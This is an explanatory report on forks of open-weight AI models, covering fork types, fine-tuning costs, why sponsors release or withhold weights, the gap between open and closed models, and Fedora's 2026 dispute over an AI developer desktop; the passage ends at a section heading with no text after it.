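# Forks of open-weight AI models and the release decisions of companies that sponsor community AI distributions

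## What is a fork of an open-weight model, and what does a sponsor do?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter on their own machines. Companies such as IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai pay to train these models and then publish them. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary best known for its version of the Linux operating system, packages and supports such models. Outsiders publish altered copies, called forks, which other outsiders alter in turn. The company that paid for the original, called its sponsor, keeps only some of its influence over what happens next, and how much it keeps depends a good deal on what it released.

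### Weights, and the quarrel over "open source"

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Developers who publish the weights seldom also publish the training data and code, so in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public models, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. A fully open model comes with its weights, data and code.

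In software, "open source" already means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and can get its source code, the text that programmers edit, in order to do so. Programmers don't write a model's weights by hand, so it is unclear which part of a model corresponds to source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, addressed this in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition requires a developer to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private if the developer cannot lawfully share them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who agree to let their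 records train a model but not to have them published. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open source offices, list Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing to meet the definition, and OLMo and Pythia, two families of research models, as meeting it.

Red Hat uses a less demanding definition. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, counts a model as open source if its weights carry an open source licence and the software around them is open source too. He argues that most outside improvements to models change the weights directly without using the original training data, and that any one item of that data has only a tenuous link to how the finished model behaves. This seems right about modifying a model, and the arithmetic further down supports it, but the definition does less to protect the freedom to study one. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond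 the Binary*, outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Granite, which is made by the company that owns Red Hat, meets Wright's definition.

Some open source advocates also remain unpersuaded by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Nearly a year after it came out, FOSS Force (2025) went back to two early critics and found that neither had changed their mind. They were Amanda Brock, a former board member, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open source definition for software.

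*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes by how complete they are, using a list of 17 components. Class III, the lowest, covers the model's architecture, its final weights and documents such as test results and a description of the data. Class II adds the code for training and testing, and Class I adds the datasets and snapshots of the weights from the middle of training. Every required component must carry an open licence, so a model whose weights come with a list of forbidden uses doesn't qualify for any class. For someone who wants to fork a model, the class matters less than which components are available, because the weights alone are enough to modify the model, but retraining it from scratch takes the data, the code and enough money.

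### Forking code and forking weights

In ordinary software, a fork is a copy of a project's code that someone develops separately from the original. Open source licences let anyone do this without asking permission, but most forks are abandoned because maintaining a separate project is a lot of work. A few rejoin the original project. For example, the maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, adopted a fork named egcs as their official version. On GitHub, forking is now the usual first step in contributing to a project. A developer copies the project, changes some lines and offers the changes back to the original.

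Offering changes back works for code because a change is a list of altered lines of text, which a maintainer can read, argue about, test and apply on top of other people's changes. A maintainer cannot review a fork of weights this way, because fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller set of data) slightly changes millions or billions of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could read. Two forks that each improve the model may also interfere with each other when combined. Ashesh Badani, chief product officer of Red Hat, wrote that forking a language model "creates a dead-end that no one else can contribute to". Red Hat has also complained that forks are expensive for a model's creators to maintain, and that the community has no settled practice for reviewing, curating or distributing them.

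Badani used the term "dead-end" while announcing InstructLab, a project that promised a way around the problem, and the term overstates it, because forks of models can themselves be forked. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 through five generations on Hugging Face, the largest public site for publishing models. These forks mostly lack a way to get their changes into the original model.

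People who fork an open-weight model get the finished weights but, unless the model is fully open, little of the material used to produce them. They start with less than people who fork an open source program, who get the same source code its first developers had.

### The kinds of model fork

Hugging Face records a model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge of its parent. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, uploaders name the parent themselves in the file that describes the model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30 per cent of models specify a parent.

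In a **full fine-tune**, the developer continues training the model on new data, and every weight may change. The architecture, meaning the number and size of the model's layers and how they connect, stays the same. The model also keeps much of what the original learned, at least when there is little new data. The resulting file is as large as the original.

An **adapter** is a correction trained to work alongside a model's original weights, which stay fixed during training. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W (a large table of numbers), the developer trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The model then runs on W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. The developer can publish A and B as a small file that works only with the right base model, or add the scaled product to W and publish an ordinary-looking set of weights.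 *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a fork of the second kind, whose developers trained an adapter for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and merged it into the compressed weights that Nvidia ships. Adapters have become the dominant way to fine-tune newer generative models, judging by the sample in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*.

**Quantised copy.** Quantising means storing each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It requires no training on new data, and the person doing it usually wants the model's behaviour to stay the same. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to load Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 810 gigabytes or more in its original 16-bit form and 405 gigabytes in 8-bit form. Rounding the weights introduces some error. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for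 Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports a relative error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent each time a 4-bit model is expanded, merged with an adapter and compressed again. Quantised copies are a modest but common kind of fork. Laufer and colleagues counted 18 direct descendants of Granite 3.1, of which 13 were quantised copies.

A **merge** combines two or more models of the same shape by averaging their weights, number by number or with a more elaborate formula, without further training. Similarly, an adapter trained on one model can be added to a related one. *QEFT* (2024) describes how the developers of Stable-Platypus2 trained an adapter on Meta's Llama 2 and then added it to StableBeluga, a different fork of Llama 2. The paper reports that the combination "surprisingly" did better than either model had before. Combining forks can evidently work, but developers find out whether it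 has by testing the result.

Forks keep so much of the original that it is usually possible to tell from the weights which model they came from. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for working out which of two related models came from the other by comparing both with other models. With a single comparison model, it placed about 96 to 97 per cent of merges on the correct side of their common ancestor. After the researchers compressed three whole families to 8 bits, it still identified the parent in all 37 parent-and-child pairs, using every available comparison model. It could not tell which models had gone into a merge.

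Distillation is different from forking, though people often mention them together. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", without copying the teacher's weights. The teacher can therefore be a closed model that the developer reaches only through a paid service, so whether others can distil a model does not depend only on whether its weights are published. Comparing the two models' weights also would not reveal the distillation. Distillation can shrink a model far more than quantising does. Solaiman and colleagues note that small distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 run on a personal computer. A developer can also combine forking and distillation by downloading one company's weights and training them on the answers of another company's model. The result is a fork of the first model and a distillation of the second.

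### What it costs to change a model, and to rebuild one

A weight matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary size in a mid-sized language model, holds 16,777,216 numbers, and a full fine-tune may change every one. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 instead trains two smaller matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the developer trains 131,072 in all, or 0.78 per cent of the original count. The product of the two matrices can still change every entry of the large one, but the rank limits those changes to combinations of 16 patterns.

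The larger saving lies in the data. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are in effect the weights and a token is a word or a piece of one. The six is made up of about two arithmetic operations per weight to run each token through the model and about four to work out the corrections. Suppose a company trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

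6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Somebody who downloads the weights and fine-tunes all of them on 10 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels, needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

That is 1.5 million times less. The size of the model cancels out, so the whole gap comes from the difference in the amount of text. On a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the fine-tune would take 20 minutes and the original training would take 57 years.

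These figures somewhat understate the difficulty of fine-tuning because they leave out the work of collecting good examples, the runs that fail, and memory, which is often what stops people in practice. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory by the figures in Solaiman and colleagues, about four times what it takes to load the model at 16 bits. Even running the 8-bit version requires at least $200,000 worth of chips. So although the largest open-weight models are available to everybody, far fewer people can use them. Adapters and quantised copies exist largely to let more people do so.

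Still, the costs differ by a factor of a million, so even large corrections would leave a model far cheaper to change than to rebuild. Where the developer has withheld the training data, money alone is not enough to rebuild it. A sponsor cannot rely on cost to stop people from altering its model, but those people depend on the sponsor, or on another company with a similar budget, for the next model worth altering.

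### What the sponsor supplies, and what it decides

A sponsor supplies most of the money, staff or computing power behind a project. Companies sponsored open source software long before anyone published model weights, most visibly through community distributions, which are packaged collections of software that outsiders help to develop. Red Hat, for example, sponsors the Linux distribution Fedora and carries legal responsibility for it. Red Hat builds its commercial Linux from Fedora's releases, but its employees made up only 35 per cent of Fedora's contributors in 2016. Fedora's governing council includes both Red Hat appointees and community representatives, who have lately been arguing over a desktop for AI developers.

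Packaging AI software in a distribution differs from releasing model weights. Fedora's contributors can fix a program's source code and rebuild it on modest machines, but they could not rebuild a model this way, only alter its weights. Some products include both software and weights, such as RHEL AI, which combines Red Hat's commercial Linux with IBM's Granite models.

A company that sponsors a model has to decide what to release, what to keep governing and what to leave to forks. These are separate choices, though announcements tend to group them under the word "open". For example, IBM released the weights of Granite 3.0 under a permissive licence, which lets others use, change and republish them with few conditions. It did not at first release enough other material to meet the Open Source AI Definition, though the Open Source Initiative observed in 2025 that more of the training code was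 being released.

Governing a model means deciding what goes into the next official version, whose contributions count and who may use the name. A company can publish weights under the most generous licence and still accept no contributions. If it does accept them, somebody has to run the training that turns them into a new official model. Red Hat says InstructLab lets a model's upstream (the original project, as opposed to the downstream users who build on it) produce regular new builds if it has sufficient infrastructure. In practice, the sponsor will often run this training.

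Forks cover everything else, such as versions for smaller machines or for a particular trade. Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, many of them made by outside developers. IBM had limited choice about this, because a company that has published weights has no technical means of reserving some kinds of modification for itself, though it can try to forbid them in the licence. Bengio and colleagues add that the company cannot recall copies already downloaded or ensure that their holders install a later fix. A sponsor makes most of its decisions about forks before any exist, when it chooses which components to publish.

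## Why do companies release model weights, and why do they stop?

Training a leading model is expensive, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without paying the company that trained it. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, quotes his remark and concludes that open weights are a tactic, not a business model.

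The revenue figures support Garman's view. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in July 2026 that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but earned 4 per cent of the revenue. Use is growing quickly. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of traffic at Vercel, a company that routes requests to many different models, rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. But a sponsor still has to earn most of its money back from something other than the models.

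### What sponsors get in return

Companies seldom spell out their commercial reasoning, so analysts infer most of it from what else each company sells.

Nvidia sells chips, and free models give people more reasons to buy computing power. Economists call two products complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other. RedMonk infers that this is why Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, and that the profit on chips covers the cost of developing them. Upload records fit this explanation. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, summarises a Hugging Face report showing that Nvidia and its rival AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of 2026, far more than anyone else. Many were tuned to the publisher's own chips. AMD's included many converted copies of very large models, although AMD released no original model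 of that size, so a chipmaker can evidently pursue this strategy with forks of other companies' work. Nvidia's chief executive also published the July 2026 industry letter against restricting open models, and the company bought Hugging Face in September, which are both consistent with this strategy.

Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it loses little when the price of using a model falls, while a company that makes its money by selling access to models loses a lot. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that performance comparable to GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 today. Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop, and says that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek in particular forced prices down in 2024. This is decent evidence that open releases lower rivals'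 prices, but it doesn't establish that Meta released Llama for that purpose. DeepSeek helped push prices down even though it sells access to its own models. Meta's stated reasons concern access, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes Mark Zuckerberg's argument that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI.

Free weights can also advertise a paid service. Matthieu Lavergne, a partner at the French investment firm Serena, told Tech Brew in *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* that the more developers adopt a company's free models, the more potential customers it has for its commercial products. He was talking about OpenAI, but his description fits the French developer Mistral at least as well. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* describes the licence of Mistral Medium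 3.5 as a modified MIT licence with a revenue carve-out, meaning that companies above a certain size don't get the same free terms. This lets small users spread the model while giving large ones a reason to contact Mistral's sales staff. Mistral first offered Mistral Large 4 as a preview through its API, the interface by which customers' programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and left the weights for later.

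RedMonk, which discloses that IBM is a client, argues that consulting and software sales offset what IBM spends on its Granite models, and that customers who rely on Granite are more closely tied to IBM than those who rely on another company's model. The models suit that business because they are small enough, at 30 billion parameters or fewer, for companies to run on their own premises for particular jobs. Red Hat's motive is clearer because it sells RHEL AI, which includes Granite.

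Chinese developers gain users abroad by releasing model weights. China's State Council promotes open-weight releases in its AI-Plus directive as a way to win adoption worldwide and depend less on American technology, according to Mozilla research reported by UC Today. RedMonk adds that public money, including an $8 billion investment fund, helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Releasing weights has worked very well as a way to gain users. Alibaba's Qwen models passed Llama in Hugging Face downloads in February 2026, by 942 million to 476 million, according to UC Today. Nine months later, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) put the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026).

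Alibaba can sell cloud computing to some of those users. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have less income from other sources, and RedMonk expects them to face harder questions about how they will pay for the next model. In an early sign of strain, DeepSeek raised its output prices on 16 August 2026 to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records this as the first list-price increase by an open developer.

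### How much of a model they release

RedMonk tracks 96 models and counts 51 per cent of them as open "in some fashion", but these releases differ widely. In September 2026 Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the requirements of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) and found that none included the data recipe, the required account of the training data. OSI-approved licences are more common, and half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data have one, according to the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

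Companies usually release weights on fairly permissive terms but withhold the training data and code. Withholding the data does little to reduce adoption, because developers can fork a model without it. The data would be far more useful to a competitor who wants to train a rival model from scratch, and might be to a copyright holder looking for grounds to sue. Safety is a weaker explanation, since people can also misuse a model without the data. Tech.eu describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The consortium wanted others to copy and adapt the model, and had much less to lose than a company would if they did.

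### Changes of course

OpenAI published the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, saying it would be too dangerous in the wrong hands. One worry was that people would flood the internet with spam. OpenAI then released the model in steps and published the full weights nine months after the announcement. That same year, according to Tech Brew, it changed from a non-profit into a partly for-profit company and took its first $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-3 followed in 2020 as a paid service without published weights. OpenAI has maintained that offering models only through an API lets it limit misuse. Keeping a model on its own servers does let a company refuse or cut off customers, but it also lets the company charge them for using the model.

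OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. In January of that year, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. David Schubmehl of the research firm IDC told Tech Brew that he saw competitive pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google. The risks of open models largely remained in 2025, but OpenAI's customers had many more alternatives than before.

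Meta became less open, then partly reversed course. It released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model and Llama 3.1's weights 96 days after the announcement, but it never released the weights of Behemoth, a much larger Llama model. In April 2026 it launched Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model "not suitable for open sourcing". In early August it announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, with the weights "coming soon". CNA counts Glimmer as an August release.

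Meta had also promised to open Spark itself, but it had not released the weights when RedMonk wrote its essay. It published them on 15 October 2026, as announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, so outsiders waited six months and received a later version than the one Meta first launched. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary.

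Alibaba had previously kept its Qwen Max models closed. With Qwen 3.8, it released a 27-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 and a 2.4-trillion-parameter model under a licence that restricts commercial use. The smaller model became popular at record speed, with more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month. Moonshot, by contrast, gave Kimi K3 a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, K2.

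RedMonk finds no clear trend towards or away from openness, and the release dates don't show one either. OpenAI and Alibaba have recently become more open and Moonshot less so, while Meta moved in both directions within a year. RedMonk suspects that some companies pulled back because the economics are uncertain. It also attributes part of American developers' reluctance to release weights to a fear of distillation, although withholding them is only a partial defence because competitors can distil closed models too.

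### How far open models trail closed ones

A company gives up less by publishing its weights if someone else would soon have published an equally good model. According to recent estimates, that would take a few months.

| Measure | Date | How far the best open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score (Mozilla) | 1 September 2026 | 3 points; the top four models are closed and the next four open |
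| Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score (Mozilla) | 1 September 2026 | 5 points; on average 8 points, or about four months |
| Length of task a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| AI World overall ranking (凤凰网) | November 2026 | 2 to 5 months |

The estimate for task length uses data from METR, a non-profit that times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

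2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

If an open model can complete tasks that take a person seven hours, the best closed model of the same date can complete tasks that take about twelve. In Mozilla's fit, which it describes as a simplified reproduction, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in a little under a year.

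Counting on that would be unwise, because open models have nearly caught up before. According to Business Standard, Mozilla's average across benchmarks put closed models 8.04 percentage points ahead in January 2024 and 0.5 points ahead that August. DeepSeek's R1 brought the gap close to zero by February 2025. Then closed models trained to reason at length pulled away again, and Mozilla's first report in 2026 put the gap at 3.3 points. Mozilla observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so one month's figure is a poor guide to the next.

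The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Open models match or beat closed ones at building websites. In a test of single-attempt web page design, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, and Fable 5's is $50. But on professional knowledge work graded by experts, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. RedMonk is more sceptical than Mozilla and cites the Vals Index, a set of practical tasks on which K3 came tenth. Mozilla warns that vendors ran most of the task-by-task comparisons.

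A lead of around four months is short, but customers evidently value it if they will pay many times more per token for it. The short lead also limits what one company can achieve by keeping a model closed. Withholding the weights to keep a capability from people who would misuse it will usually delay them by only months, unless other developers also withhold theirs.

### Commerce or safety?

In Kitson's report, Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, cites security and performance as reasons not to open its most advanced models. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews initially caused most delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights, but that commercial considerations now do. It notes that Chinese developers typically publish within 10 to 14 days, while American ones often take a hundred or more, if they publish at all. Commercial considerations could explain this gap, since American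 companies have more paid business to protect, but so could longer testing.

The release of Muse Spark is similarly ambiguous. Meta opened it once it had something better to sell, as a company protecting its revenue would. But Meta also gave the open version additional safety training and says the model met its risk framework's thresholds for release. Other developers had published strong models by October, so the marginal risk of releasing Spark (the risk it added beyond that of existing models) was probably lower than in April. A model's commercial value and its marginal risk both tend to fall as competitors catch up. Concern for either revenue or safety would lead a company to hold back its best model at first and release it later, so the two motives can't be distinguished by the order of events.

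Licences are better evidence of a company's motives. A company that fears misuse has to keep the weights to itself, because someone planning a cyberattack can download them and ignore the terms. If it fears competitors, it can publish the weights and forbid other firms to sell access, because cloud providers are likely to follow the terms. Alibaba restricted the largest Qwen 3.8 in this way, and Meta did something similar with Muse Spark Open. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it offers the model as a service. The newspaper interprets this as protection against cloud rivals, and it is hard to see what safety purpose the threshold could serve.

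Some companies, however, have given up income or time. Anthropic declined to offer the public its Mythos model, even as a paid service, because it feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could have protected its product just by keeping the weights private, so its refusal to sell access is real evidence of concern about misuse, though RedMonk sees a commercial incentive in the company's warnings about open-weight models. Among the companies that do publish weights, OpenAI tested what a hostile user could do with gpt-oss, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Such steps can delay a release, which is a real sacrifice when a lead lasts four months.

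Commercial interests explain more of what sponsors withhold, at least for training data and the right to resell access. For the few most capable models, the reason is still unclear, and a company's explanation after the fact won't settle it. If a company published its release thresholds in advance, along with the results for both its open and closed models, outsiders could check whether any model met the thresholds but stayed closed. Muse Wonder would be a good first model to check. If it also meets the thresholds that Meta applied to Muse Spark Open, then Meta's framework is not the reason it is closed.

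## Who decides in a community project that a company pays for?

Meta alone decides whether Muse Wonder stays closed, and most sponsors of open-weight models also decide alone. Companies that pay for open source software more often share some power with the outsiders who help write it. Formal votes are only part of that power. The trademark's owner can stop others from using the project's name, whoever runs the servers controls what gets built and distributed there, and whoever pays the developers has a large say in what they work on.

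### Three ways to run a project

Until September 2022, Meta alone controlled PyTorch, the free software most AI researchers use to build and train their models. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, use the case to distinguish access rights from control rights. PyTorch's licence gave everyone access rights, the freedom to use and change the technology, but Meta kept control rights, the power to decide what happens to it later. Meta ran its own products on the newest version of the code. The public copy was in effect a mirror of an internal one, and only Meta employees could enter changes into it.

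Red Hat shares control of Fedora with the distribution's contributors. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Council Charter* gives Red Hat three seats on the governing council, for the project leader, the community architect and the operations architect. Contributors and their teams choose five more members, two of them in a general election. Another two to four seats go to the leaders of "community initiatives", which the Council adopts as priorities for about 18 months. When the Council approves an initiative, its leader usually also gains a vote on the Council's other decisions.

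Significant decisions need at least three votes in favour and none against, so any member can block one. A member who does so must give specific reasons and suggest changes that would make the proposal acceptable. The project leader no longer has the special veto that existed under the board, which the Council replaced in 2014. If members cannot agree, they can ask the project leader to decide if all of them consider the Council deadlocked, or if a majority wants this after 14 days. Red Hat hires the project leader with the Council's advice and consent.

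The number of seats understates Red Hat's presence on the Fedora Council. In the Fedora Project's list of council members, *Fedora Council의 현재 구성원*, the biographies of both elected representatives, Aleksandra Fedorova and Miro Hrončok, describe work at Red Hat. The company also has influence through the project's build tools. According to LWN, a Linux news site, a Fedora initiative has been working to move some of the project's editions to Konflux, a build system whose development Red Hat leads.

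A company can also hand its project to a foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch in September 2022. The PyTorch Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open source projects. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the PyTorch Foundation's board at the start, and IBM, Intel, Huawei and others followed in 2023. The board votes on strategy and admitting new members, but it leaves technical leadership to the original maintainers. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could merge changes into the official code.

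| | PyTorch under Meta | Fedora | PyTorch under a foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Meta's management | A council of company appointees, community representatives and initiative leaders | A board of member companies |
| Trademark | Meta | Red Hat owns it; the Council decides on its use | The Linux Foundation |
| Servers | Meta keeps the master copy of the code | Red Hat supplies much of the infrastructure | Meta still kept the master copy in July 2024 |
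| Payroll | Meta employs the people who approve changes | Red Hat employs the project leader and many contributors | Each company pays its own developers |

### The proposal for an AI desktop

A 2026 dispute among contributors over a version of the distribution for AI developers severely tested Fedora's system. They disagreed about packaging AI software. No one proposed releasing model weights, and the planned products did not include a model.

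Gordon Messmer, a Red Hat engineer who also packages software for Fedora, published the plan at the end of March as *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Objective* (Messmer, 2026). He argued that AI tools are hard to set up on Fedora, partly because the steps vary by chipmaker, and that this difficulty turns people away. He wanted Fedora to offer a complete system that worked with chips from AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia as soon as a user installed it. Fedora would also publish ready-made software environments for machine learning and give developers a place to show their work. The plan covered Fedora releases 45 through 47.

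One version of the system would contain only Fedora's own software. Two others would add CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for running calculations on its chips. Messmer classed these two as Remixes, Fedora's term for derived systems that may include software from elsewhere. The first Remix would include the part of CUDA needed to run programs, which Nvidia allows others to redistribute. The second would include the full toolkit for writing CUDA programs. If legal or policy problems prevented Fedora from distributing the second Remix, Messmer hoped Nvidia would publish it instead.

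He also said that the new system would not include software that monitored its users, that its tools would not connect to remote AI services unless the user set them up to, and that Fedora's existing editions would not gain any AI tools.

The technical part of the plan concerned the kernel, the core of an operating system, through which programs reach the hardware. Fedora moves all its users to each new kernel series soon after it appears. Nvidia publishes an open source kernel driver for its chips but develops it outside the main Linux code, so a new kernel can break the driver. Fedora's kernel maintainers decline to build it because waiting for a repaired version could delay a kernel update for everybody. Users therefore compile the driver on their own machines. Messmer complained that they often interrupt the compilation without realising it, or find after an update that the driver no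 longer works. He wanted Fedora to offer a second, long-term kernel that would receive fixes but few other changes, and to build Nvidia's driver for it. That would have required the Fedora Engineering Steering Committee, which rules on technical changes, to revisit its policy of shipping only one kernel.

### Approval and withdrawal

Messmer asked for a formal vote on 15 April by opening a ticket, *Community Initiative Proposal* (gordonmessmer, 2026). On 6 May, all six Council members who voted approved the plan as a 12-month initiative. Jef Spaleta, the project leader, was to sponsor it on the Council, and Messmer would get a Council seat. Because some members were absent, the Council left the decision open to objections for two days, until 8 May. That is shorter than the three to seven days Fedora's charter suggests even for minor decisions that the Council can easily reverse.

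Justin Wheeler, who holds Red Hat's community architect seat, changed his vote to no before the deadline. He called the kernel plan a "massive structural shift" and wrote that it needed agreement from Fedora's legal and engineering people. He thought that Messmer had not taken enough account of what the kernel experts had told him, and that Nvidia-related driver work due in late 2026 could complicate matters further. Wheeler would lift his block only if the proposal incorporated the kernel experts' feedback and included a chart of the project's inputs, outputs and long-term maintainers.

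Hrončok withdrew his vote a few days later. He had assumed a plan that only added things to Fedora would not be controversial. Most of the feedback that changed his mind arrived after the vote. He wrote that, as an elected representative, he had to understand these objections before he could approve the plan with a clear conscience.

Wheeler later explained his vote more fully in *Fedora Council Meeting (2026-05-06)* (2026). He said he had contacted contributors privately after voting and found that the way the Council was making the decision upset them more than the technology did. He described his no vote as a deliberate pause and "not a hard veto". This explanation emphasizes the kernel much less than his comment on the ticket did, although the two are compatible.

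The proposer and both of the members who stopped him had ties to Red Hat, so this was not clearly a case of a community defeating its corporate sponsor. The public discussion doesn't show what Red Hat's management wanted.

### What the two sides argued

Rudra (2026) reports in *Heavy Community Backlash Blocks Fedora's AI Developer Desktop Initiative* that the discussion had more than 180 replies by mid-May. Several objectors thought CUDA conflicted with Fedora's commitment to free software. Hans de Goede wanted the project to concentrate on open alternatives such as AMD's ROCm and Intel's oneAPI, and Tim Flink asked whether the initiative was mainly a way of getting CUDA onto something close to Fedora. Neal Gompa argued that Fedora had used its refusal to ship proprietary software to push manufacturers towards open drivers, and would lose some of that leverage. Messmer answered that Nvidia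 came up so often because its hardware had the largest gaps to fill, and that Fedora could build a community for the other chips with less engineering.

A member of the steering committee replied that Nvidia's open driver already worked with the latest kernel, but that Fedora lacked a way to rebuild drivers automatically after each update. He added that Red Hat does not generally assign its kernel developers to work on Fedora, so existing bug reports go unanswered. He wanted people to deal with those before anyone added another kernel. Messmer thought it unreasonable to expect that much work from Red Hat. He saw the shortage of kernel developers as a reason to add a long-term kernel, which would let users keep receiving security fixes while developers repaired whatever a new version had broken.

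Messmer explained why users would benefit from a second kernel, but the objectors had the stronger argument about the work involved, since somebody would have to test and maintain it. Messmer acknowledged the extra testing, and his plan still left finding developers for the kernel until later.

Spaleta's broader argument for the initiative, as reported in It's FOSS's *After Ubuntu, Now Fedora is Jumping Onto the AI Bandwagon*, was that the projects Fedora draws on already use AI in their development, and that Fedora could do more good by promoting local and more ethical tools than by letting others set the direction. He had also written in the *Fedora AI Developer Desktop Objective* thread that he would love to be able to name preferred local models one day, if they met the community's ethical concerns, and have the new system turn them on by default. This was about as close as the dispute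 came to addressing which weights Fedora should distribute.

Fabio Valentini, a member of the steering committee, feared that adopting any official objective with "AI" in its title would drive away users and contributors. Spaleta responded that he had "zero evidence" of users leaving for that reason, a remark quoted in the headline of Hale's *I have zero evidence in front of me*. He also wrote that he was "absolutely not concerned about the reputational damage", in a post that OSnews quotes. Fernando F. Mancera, a long-time contributor, left because of the proposal, saying that he saw no way to take it forward as a community. One departure is weak evidence of a wider loss, but a volunteer project cannot easily replace an experienced contributor, and Spaleta's "zero evidence" remark was only about users.

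Many of the complaints were about procedure. Valentini learned that the proposal was up for a vote only because he happened to come across the Council's meeting online. Another participant wondered why nobody seemed to have contacted the Council's members until after they had voted. The proposal had been public for more than five weeks by then, so the Council could reasonably have thought people had had time to respond. But those following the long technical discussion may not have known that a binding decision was near.

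### The revised proposal and the end of the initiative process

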